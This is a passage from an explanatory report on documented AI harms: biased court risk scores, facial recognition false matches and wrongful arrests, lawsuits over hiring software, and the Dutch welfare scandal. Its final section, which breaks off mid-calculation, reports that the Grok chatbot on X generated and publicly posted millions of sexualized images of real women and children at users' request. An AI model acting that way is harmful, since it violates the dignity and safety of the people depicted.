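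The health researchers could check diagnoses and blood tests instead of relying on a proxy. Auditors of court software can't do the equivalent, because there is no record of undetected crimes. They can show that COMPAS predicted arrests about equally well for Black and white defendants, but not how much of the difference in the two groups' arrest rates is due to crime and how much to policing.

### Risk scores against judges

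A biased score could still improve on judges deciding alone. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimates that New York City could use an algorithm to jail 42 percent fewer defendants before trial without more crime. In another simulation, the city jails as many people as before but chooses them by algorithm, and crime falls by up to 24.7 percent.

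Such a comparison is difficult mainly because court records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. The researchers got around this partly by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 percent of defendants and a stricter one 80 percent, and both receive similar cases. The researchers can start with the defendants the lenient judge released, remove those the algorithm rates riskiest until 80 percent of all that judge's defendants remain, and compare this group's crimes with those of the defendants the stricter judge released. The outcomes are known because everyone in both groups was released.

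A harder objection is that judges may have aims that the algorithm leaves out, such as sparing a defendant who would lose a job. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that the city's judges are supposed to base release decisions on whether the defendant will return to court. This makes it easier to say what counts as a mistake. In a separate paper, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This minimum supports the case for better predictions but does not show that most judges predict badly.

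Kleinberg's group built its algorithm for research, and the scores that courts use have done less well. Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a randomized trial in which judges received a risk score and recommendation in some cases but not in others. They counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail from a defendant who would otherwise have committed misconduct, or did not require it from one who would have committed none. The recommendations did not make the judges more accurate. Decisions made by the score alone or by a large language model would have been worse than the judges' decisions.

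Researchers have since run a related trial in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses it to compare judges alone, judges with a score and the score alone, and to design a better instrument. The researchers had all the information the judges had, including sworn police statements giving the reasons for an arrest. This reduces the risk, present in most such comparisons, that judges were reacting to information the researchers lacked.

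### What judges do with the scores

The gains in the New York simulation depend on judges following the algorithm, and in practice they often do not. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the introduction of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. An earlier version of the paper adds that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The judges were also consistently lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending.

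Leniency toward young offenders is not necessarily an error, because many people think youth makes an offender less to blame, and the score measured only risk. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), Stevenson and Doleac calculated that strictly following the recommendations would have made incarceration less likely, but would have slightly increased reoffending and led to relatively longer sentences for young defendants.

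Selective use of a score can also create differences that an audit of the score alone would not find. The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, possibly because judges who follow the algorithm are blamed less if the defendant commits a crime. In another version of the paper, Albright reports that the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

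Uneven use had a different effect in Kentucky after the state changed its bail law. Rural defendants had been about 8 percentage points more likely than city and suburban defendants to stay in jail before trial. That gap shrank and then reversed, partly because the law had a larger effect in rural areas.

Judges in these studies relied on advice much less than the participants in Wilson's hiring experiment did. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. COMPAS's false positive rates therefore can't tell us how much extra time defendants spent in jail. If judges mostly disregard risk scores, biased scores do less harm than their error rates suggest, and good scores also help less.

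### Old scores and new systems

The health audit is strong evidence that software can inherit a social inequality and pass it on in real decisions. The inequality was already in what the health system had spent on Black patients, so the software could pick it up without the prejudiced writing from which language models learn stereotypes. Leaving race out of the data did not help. The kind of edit that Karvonen and Marks made to language models would not help either, because a program with no trace of race in its calculations could still predict costs, and costs would still understate the needs of Black patients.

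It is less clear that the program made anyone worse off than before. Obermeyer and colleagues compared it with a fairer program, not with doctors who chose patients without any score. Those doctors might have overlooked the same people, or others. The court studies do compare against unaided judges, and their results are mixed.

The figures from both audits are more than ten years old and apply only to the versions in use at the time. But the same mechanism can operate wherever a program predicts a recorded outcome that reflects unequal treatment, such as supervisors' ratings in hiring, income in credit scoring or past investigations in welfare fraud detection. Chouldechova's equation holds for any yes-or-no prediction, including one from a language model.

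Language models are harder to audit in this way, because a chatbot is not built to predict a single outcome that auditors can look up. A hospital that used one to rank patients could still store its answers and later check what happened to the patients. If the hospital waited two years, as ProPublica did, the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the results were ready.

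## Facial recognition: error rates over time and wrongful arrests

Facial recognition is a good test of the prediction that AI's harms will get worse before they get better, because an American government laboratory has published the technology's error rates by race, sex and age since 2019. The best programs' error rates now barely differ between groups when they compare good photographs. But British police kept an older, biased program and went back to a setting that made the bias worse, and American police have continued to arrest people who merely look like a suspect.

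### How a face search works

A facial recognition program turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, much as a word embedding does for a word. It is trained on many photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. To compare two faces, it calculates a score for how similar their lists are, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the program miss more true ones.

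Unlocking a phone takes a single comparison. When police look for an unknown person, the program compares the suspect's picture with every face in a database, so even a tiny error rate adds up. If a comparison between two strangers has a probability *f* of producing a false match, and the database holds *N* strangers, then

expected false matches per search = *N* × *f*

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

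At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of ten million faces produces about 10 false matches on average and almost always at least one. A search of 180,000 faces at the same rate has a 16 percent chance of producing any.

A larger database also magnifies differences between groups. If one group's false match rate is ten times another's, a search among ten million similar people will produce about 100 false matches instead of 10. *FRTE Demographics*, a page of test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns of this effect. It adds that some programs do not search by making separate comparisons, so this calculation does not fit them.

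### Errors by group since 2018

Much of the concern about biased facial recognition goes back to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female, and found the most errors for darker-skinned women. Matching two photographs is a different task, although Privacy SOS and others have treated the two as the same. NIST advised caution in drawing conclusions from such studies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics*.

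In 2019, NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 companies on 18.27 million photographs. It found that demographic groups differed much more in false matches than in misses, and that many but not all of the algorithms had this problem. According to ID Tech, some algorithms misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men, and Black women had the most false matches in database searches. But NIST could detect no difference in false matches between groups for six suppliers of search programs, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. So even in 2019 the bias was a fault of particular programs, and a careful buyer could have avoided it.

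The two kinds of error have different causes. Misses depend heavily on picture quality, and poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned face. False matches occur even between excellent pictures, when a program gives pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another. NIST says that having too few pictures of a group in the training data can cause this. In that case the bias comes from missing data rather than human prejudice, and adding pictures may fix it.

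NIST now tests new algorithms as companies submit them. It sets each algorithm's threshold to allow 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then compares the rates for people of different ages, sexes and regions of birth. NIST's Patrick Grother has also tracked one Denver company's algorithms from 2017 to 2026. In his slides, he describes "broad durable gains" and names the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

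### The British police database

British police took that risk. They search about 19 million photographs of people in custody with a program made by the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, tested the program with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database, and in 3,914 the volunteer was not, so any match was false. These are the results in percent:

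| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, all searches | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 14.9 | 8.4 |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the figure for white women probably comes from a single volunteer (its standard error is as large as the figure itself). Lowering the threshold to 0.70 cuts the ratio to about 5 but widens the gap from 10 to 57 percentage points, so the size of the bias depends on the threshold as well as the program. A false match puts at risk someone in the database who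 resembles the suspect and usually belongs to the same group.

Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that this cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and their leaders reversed the change a month later. In the laboratory's test, a stricter threshold removed most false matches and lost few true ones, which suggests that many of the missing leads may have been false. But true matches may also have fallen below the threshold, because street cameras take worse pictures than the volunteers did.

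The government has not disclosed the current threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the setting police use finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches in which that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, achieving that rate required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The real database is about 100 times the size of the test database, which makes false matches more likely.

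The Home Office relies on people to catch the errors. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at each match and then seek other evidence. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many innocent people they had questioned. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

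The government has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), the same laboratory tested it on the same pictures. Across a range of thresholds, the program found the right person every time and made no false matches for any group. Differences reappeared only outside that range, for example at a very strict setting, where it found 90.2 percent of Black women and 95.3 percent of Black men. The program will probably do worse on blurry video, since the volunteers' pictures were mostly good. But the test shows that a buyer can remove most of the measured bias by switching software.

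Police could perhaps have reduced the bias sooner. They were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when version 5.9 was current, and the company says its upgrades greatly reduced the bias (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office planned to introduce the Idemia program in 2026.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

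Detroit police handcuffed Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters in January 2020. A facial recognition search had matched a suspected shoplifter with Williams's expired driver's license photo, and the police held him for 30 hours before they realized their mistake, according to the Columbus Free Press. His was the first publicly documented wrongful arrest in the country based on a facial recognition match.

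Kimberlee Williams, who is not related to that case, spent six months in jail. In June 2021, security staff at a military base in Oklahoma found that she was wanted for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, describe how this happened:

1. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the thief to a national list of police and private investigators.
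2. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name and photograph.
3. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition had identified her, but not who had run the search or how.
4. The investigator told police in two other counties only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case.
5. Detectives compared the photographs, thought they looked alike and did not check whether she had been in Maryland.

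Robert Dillon was wrongly accused of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He told police that he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). The suspect was a regular customer, and a search of license plate records found no sign of Dillon's car near the restaurant. Police left both facts out of their warrant application, according to *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida. The ACLU helped Dillon sue in June 2026.

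According to Dillon's complaint, the program rated him a "93%" candidate and the lead officer treated this as a near-certain identification (Recording Law, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2026). But a similarity score measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person. A stranger in a large database can get a high score. Each program has its own scale, so the British laboratory used thresholds below 1 for Cognitec and above 3,000 for Idemia.

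Two more lawsuits made news in late 2026. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, is suing Fargo, North Dakota, after being accused of bank thefts that occurred while she was at home. She spent about six months in custody, though ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that part of this time was due to alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. In November, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit proceed against the detective who had him jailed for check fraud. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

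### Failures of police procedure

In these cases the software supplied a name, and the police failed to check it properly. Yu and Wessler list differences that officers should have noticed. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police wanted. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

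Comparing the photographs again is a poor check on a face search, because the search picks out people who resemble the suspect. An officer who sees a resemblance has learned almost nothing new. A witness who picks the lookalike from a photo lineup also adds almost nothing if the others in it look less like the suspect. Such lineups contributed to at least seven of the known wrongful arrests. Evidence that does not depend on the person's face, such as phone records or an alibi, is a much better test.

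Many police departments already tell officers that a match is only a lead. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) argues that such warnings are not enough, because the search result can taint the next step of the investigation. Detroit adopted a stricter rule when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a photo lineup. Indiana has passed a similar law.

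More accurate software would prevent some of these arrests but not all. If the real culprit is not in the database, a program can only return nothing or a lookalike. Police also do not always control the search. In Reno, Nevada, they arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR match*).

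### How many wrongful arrests

The ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States by June 2026, up from seven in April 2024 and 14 in April 2026 (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match*, 2026). The increase mostly reflects when the cases became public. The 14 cases on the April 2026 list are spread almost evenly by date of arrest, with one to three in each year from 2019 to 2025. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to appear on the list, so the totals for recent years will probably grow.

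The true number is almost certainly higher. The April list omits both Osorio and Francisco Arteaga. New Jersey authorities detained Arteaga for four years after a misidentification in 2019, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Many defendants never learn that police used the technology. The database cites a Washington Post investigation, which found that Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests, and that fewer than 7 percent of defendants were told. An innocent person who doesn't know about the search has no reason to report a false match, and may plead guilty or not pursue the matter after prosecutors drop the case.

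Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, though Kimberlee Williams and Dillon are white. Nine of the first ten were Black, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. Biased software is one possible reason, but police may also search for Black suspects more often. The British laboratory calculated that the mix of people in the pictures police submit can affect who is falsely matched more than the software's bias does.

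### Fewer errors per search, more searches

British police ran just over half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024, or about 6,000 a month. By December 2025 they were running about 25,000 a month. With four times as many searches, the number of false matches falls only if the rate per search drops by more than three-quarters. In the laboratory's test, raising the old program's threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false matches by more than 90 percent, and the new program can eliminate them. Total harm could fall even as use grows, but only if police accept settings that give them fewer leads.

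Live facial recognition cameras scan people whom nobody suspects of anything. London's Metropolitan Police scanned 3.1 million faces and recorded 10 false alerts, eight of them for Black or other ethnic minority people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That is about three false alerts per million faces, so the harm per scan is very low. Immigration officers have also begun to use live cameras. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* reports that the UK Border Force tried them in February 2026 on the ferry route between Dublin and Holyhead, scanning thousands of faces.

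More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition. Elsewhere in the country, weak disclosure rules leave the number of searches and mistakes unknown. The number of known wrongful arrests has held steady at one to three a year. Better software may have offset growing use, or most wrongful arrests may never have become public.

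## Lawsuits and inquiries over hiring and welfare systems

The best-known lawsuits over hiring software, like several of the wrongful-arrest lawsuits, are still only allegations. How much a case proves depends on the stage it has reached. A complaint gives one side's account. If the defendant asks the court to dismiss it, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would amount to breaking the law. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls this motion "basically a legal 'So what?'" A judge who refuses to dismiss lets the case go on but has not decided that the defendant did anything wrong. Findings of fact come later, from a judgment based on evidence or from an official inquiry. Hiring software has led mostly to complaints so far, but a Dutch welfare scandal led to official findings of discrimination.

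### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. Employers use Workday's platform to collect and sort job applications. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes his allegations that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform from 2017 onward and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing on contract at Hewlett Packard. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so a program could have inferred his race.

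A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 8 offers for every 100 applications, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Someone with average odds would almost never be rejected 100 times in a row, but many people apply for jobs where their odds are far below average. An applicant with a 2 percent chance each time would have a 13 percent chance of 100 straight rejections (0.98^100), so among millions of applicants this would happen to many people without any discrimination.

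Mobley first had to show that American discrimination law covered Workday. The law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday is neither in the ordinary sense. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, but she let him try again (Proskauer, *Job Applicant’s Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*). He then argued that Workday was an agent of the employers. Lin accepted this theory in July 2024 because the law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the job of rejecting applicants.

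Lin illustrated the problem with a hypothetical vendor whose software secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they have not discriminated on purpose, and if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She contrasted this vendor with the maker of a spreadsheet, who would not be responsible if an employer used it to sort applicants by age. Mobley's midnight rejection suggests that a computer made the decision, but the computer may only have applied a simple rule that the employer had set, such as a required qualification. In that case Workday would be like the maker of the spreadsheet.

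Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The main federal claims instead allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. Plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity. If 40 percent of younger applicants and 30 percent of older ones received a top rating, for example, that could satisfy the first requirement. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the ratings affected who advanced, since employers can ignore them.

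### The nationwide age group

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over from across the country to join the age claim together. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group by what happened to an application submitted since September 24, 2020:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened it.
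2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Candidate Skills Match, one of the disputed features, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left open whether a label below "strong" counts as a refusal to recommend.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might be invited to sue. Lin answered that the scale of any discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. Workday also pointed out that Mobley and four other plaintiffs were not qualified for every job they sought, and that some of their applications had led to interviews or offers. Lin held that this did not matter yet, because the alleged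 injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Applicants can seek an order to stop the practice without showing that they would have got the job, but they may need to show more to collect damages. Even if the plaintiffs win, therefore, the case might not reveal how many people lost work because of the software.

More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit. This number measures interest in the case rather than harm, because the court approved the group under a lenient standard and has not checked whether the software scored each member.

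### The rulings of 2026 and Workday's defense

Workday argued next that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this in March 2026, HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still disagree. Private lawsuits like this one have become more important since April 2025, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes.

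On June 22, 2026, Lin also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed. Workday had argued that the law does not protect people in other states who apply for jobs outside California. Lin replied that the alleged wrongdoing took place at Workday's California headquarters, where the company designs and runs the software. If her reasoning holds, one state's law could protect applicants across the country from any screening company based in that state. She also kept a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who alleges that hiring software can screen people out over signs of medical leave or recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in a work history as an example. This would be bias through a proxy, as in the hospital program that used spending as a measure of illness.

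Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin threw out two additions because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to make them. One was a claim of bias against Asian Americans, and the other was a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it screens its own applicants with the same procedures. Neither decision was about whether the software is biased.

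In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring claims about race, sex, age and disability as class actions. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports its arguments, which are the most detailed defense so far. Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that for most of the 15,000 people in the age group, there is no evidence that the AI scored them.

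The best of these arguments compares employers. The plaintiffs' sworn statements describe applications to 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says the outcomes were the same in both groups, either rejection or no reply. If so, the plaintiffs' experiences do not suggest that the AI caused those outcomes. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejections wherever they applied, so the comparison can't show that the features are harmless either. A proper test would compare the success rates of all older and younger applicants in both groups of employers.

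Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. This is a defendant's account of its opponents' evidence, and Lin has not ruled on it. The hearing on whether people may sue together is set for March 9, 2027, four years after Mobley sued. It will not decide whether Workday's software discriminates.

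### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Two other job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, have challenged hiring software without having to prove bias. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that gives people rights over consumer reports, such as the credit histories that lenders buy. A company that supplies such a report for a hiring decision must follow disclosure rules, and applicants must have a chance to correct mistakes.

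The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) reports their claim that the company secretly rates each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5 and compiles a dossier. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists alleged sources, including social media profiles, location data and online activity, and alleged labels, including "team player" and "introvert". The plaintiffs also say the platform filters out low-ranked candidates before anyone sees their applications. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* reports that Eightfold denies the allegations. The case began in a California state court and has since moved to federal court.

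A win for Kistler and Bhaumik would help indirectly with detecting bias, because applicants who received their Eightfold scores could compare them with other people's. Hardly anyone rejected through such software can do that now. The outcome of the case would not itself show whether the scores are biased.

### Amazon's abandoned tool

Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's software learns from employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases. Workday disputes this. Amazon built a tool that did learn from the company's past applicants. The clearest account is an October 2018 Reuters article by Jeffrey Dastin, who spoke to five people familiar with the project.

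In 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It trained the models on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had noticed that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and more to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

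Amazon's engineers made the models ignore the gendered words they had found, but could not be sure that the models would not use other signs of an applicant's sex. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people for jobs.

The episode is good evidence that a hiring model can learn to prefer men from a company's records without anyone asking it to, but poor evidence of harm to applicants. Reuters's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The models also predate today's language models, many of which slightly favor women in laboratory tests of résumé screening.

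The record on hiring is so thin that the most informative public case is a tool abandoned almost a decade ago. More than 80 percent of American employers use AI in hiring, according to surveys that Claims Journal cites, yet few applicants have sued. Experts quoted there suggest that many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI, and that such cases are hard to bring.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

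Investigators had far more material to examine in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay ruinous sums. The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and can later reclaim money they were not entitled to. Software, officials and law all contributed to the scandal in different ways, though people often attribute it to an algorithm.

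From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on earlier cases to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewing official was not told why an application had scored high. Without that information, an official had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

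In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality was not needed to judge the risk, because foreign citizens living legally in the country could also receive the benefit. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Unlike anything in the Workday case, this was a public body's conclusion about what a system did, reached after examining the system's records.

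Officials also discriminated without the model. The regulator found that they had used nationality when looking for organized fraud. A special team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used a suspect agency. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticized one such operation, which affected 232 families.

The authority and the courts applied the law in a way that turned small errors into large debts. A parent who could not prove having paid the full personal contribution could lose the entire benefit, so someone who had received €10,000 and could not document a €500 payment might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Officials also refused payment plans to many parents whom they labeled deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

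A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had asked for compensation, and the authorities had recognized about 40,000 of them as victims. Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000, which comes to about €1.2 billion before further damages and canceled debts.

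The inquiries of 2020 did not establish how many of those 40,000 families had come under suspicion because of the model's score, and some clearly had not, so the figure is not a count of people harmed by AI. A model without the nationality input would have spread the checks more fairly, but the families it selected would have faced the same demands for repayment. Under a milder law, the same biased model would still have caused many unjustified checks, but far fewer bankruptcies.

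### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it developed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for closer review. The city gave journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* unusual access to the project, and they published the results in June 2025. The model used 15 characteristics of an applicant, excluding nationality, sex and age, and people could inspect its calculations. The city paid for outside advice, tested for bias and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

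The first version was trained on about 3,400 earlier investigations. Although it did not use nationality, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers then changed how much individual past cases counted in training, and the difference became much smaller in their tests.

The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. Smart Check also flagged more people for investigation than the city's caseworkers did and was no better at finding cases that needed investigating. Amsterdam ended the project that November.

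Chance may explain part of the reversal, since a pilot of this size contains a limited number of wrong flags for each group. New applicants may also have differed from the people in the old investigations. Either way, a model that passes a fairness test on past data can fail it in use. The model's poor accuracy was a simpler reason to drop it, because the city would have investigated more people for no gain. The decision returned the work to caseworkers, but the model's failure does not show that their choices were fair.

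### What outsiders have not been able to test

Of these cases, the Dutch findings are the strongest evidence that people built bias into a scoring system and used it on real applicants. The findings were possible because a regulator could demand a public authority's records. Nobody has published a comparable examination of Workday's or Eightfold's software in use, and the Workday plaintiffs have had trouble obtaining the data needed for one.

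In May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had selected it in order to give legal advice. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups. Without the results, outsiders can't check either this claim or the claim that the products discriminate.

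Beeler also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to release reports on the makeup of its own workforce, since it uses the same AI tools in its hiring. Those reports may show whom Workday employs, but an audit like the one of the hospital program would need the score, age or race, qualifications and result of every applicant, including those employers rejected.

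## Sexual images made without consent

Making sexual images of people without their consent is deliberate misuse, unlike the bias in hiring and welfare software. Faking such an image convincingly used to take skill and time, but now anyone can do it by giving an AI tool a photograph and a request. Many of these images would probably not exist without AI, but the most widely quoted statistics exaggerate how fast the problem has grown.

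Schools saw the change early. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey made fake nude images of more than 30 female classmates from their social media photos, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). The school temporarily suspended one boy. A Louisiana middle school later expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making such images of her and her friends. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case in Zacatecas, Mexico, in which someone reportedly made and sold sexual images of at least 400 minors at one school.

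### Grok on X

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, the social network Musk also owns. In late December 2025, X users flooded that account with requests to alter real photos of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimate in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. It posted them over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

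The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made a separate estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 9, and sorted them with the help of AI. It classed 12,995 as sexualized, which gives

4.6 million × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million

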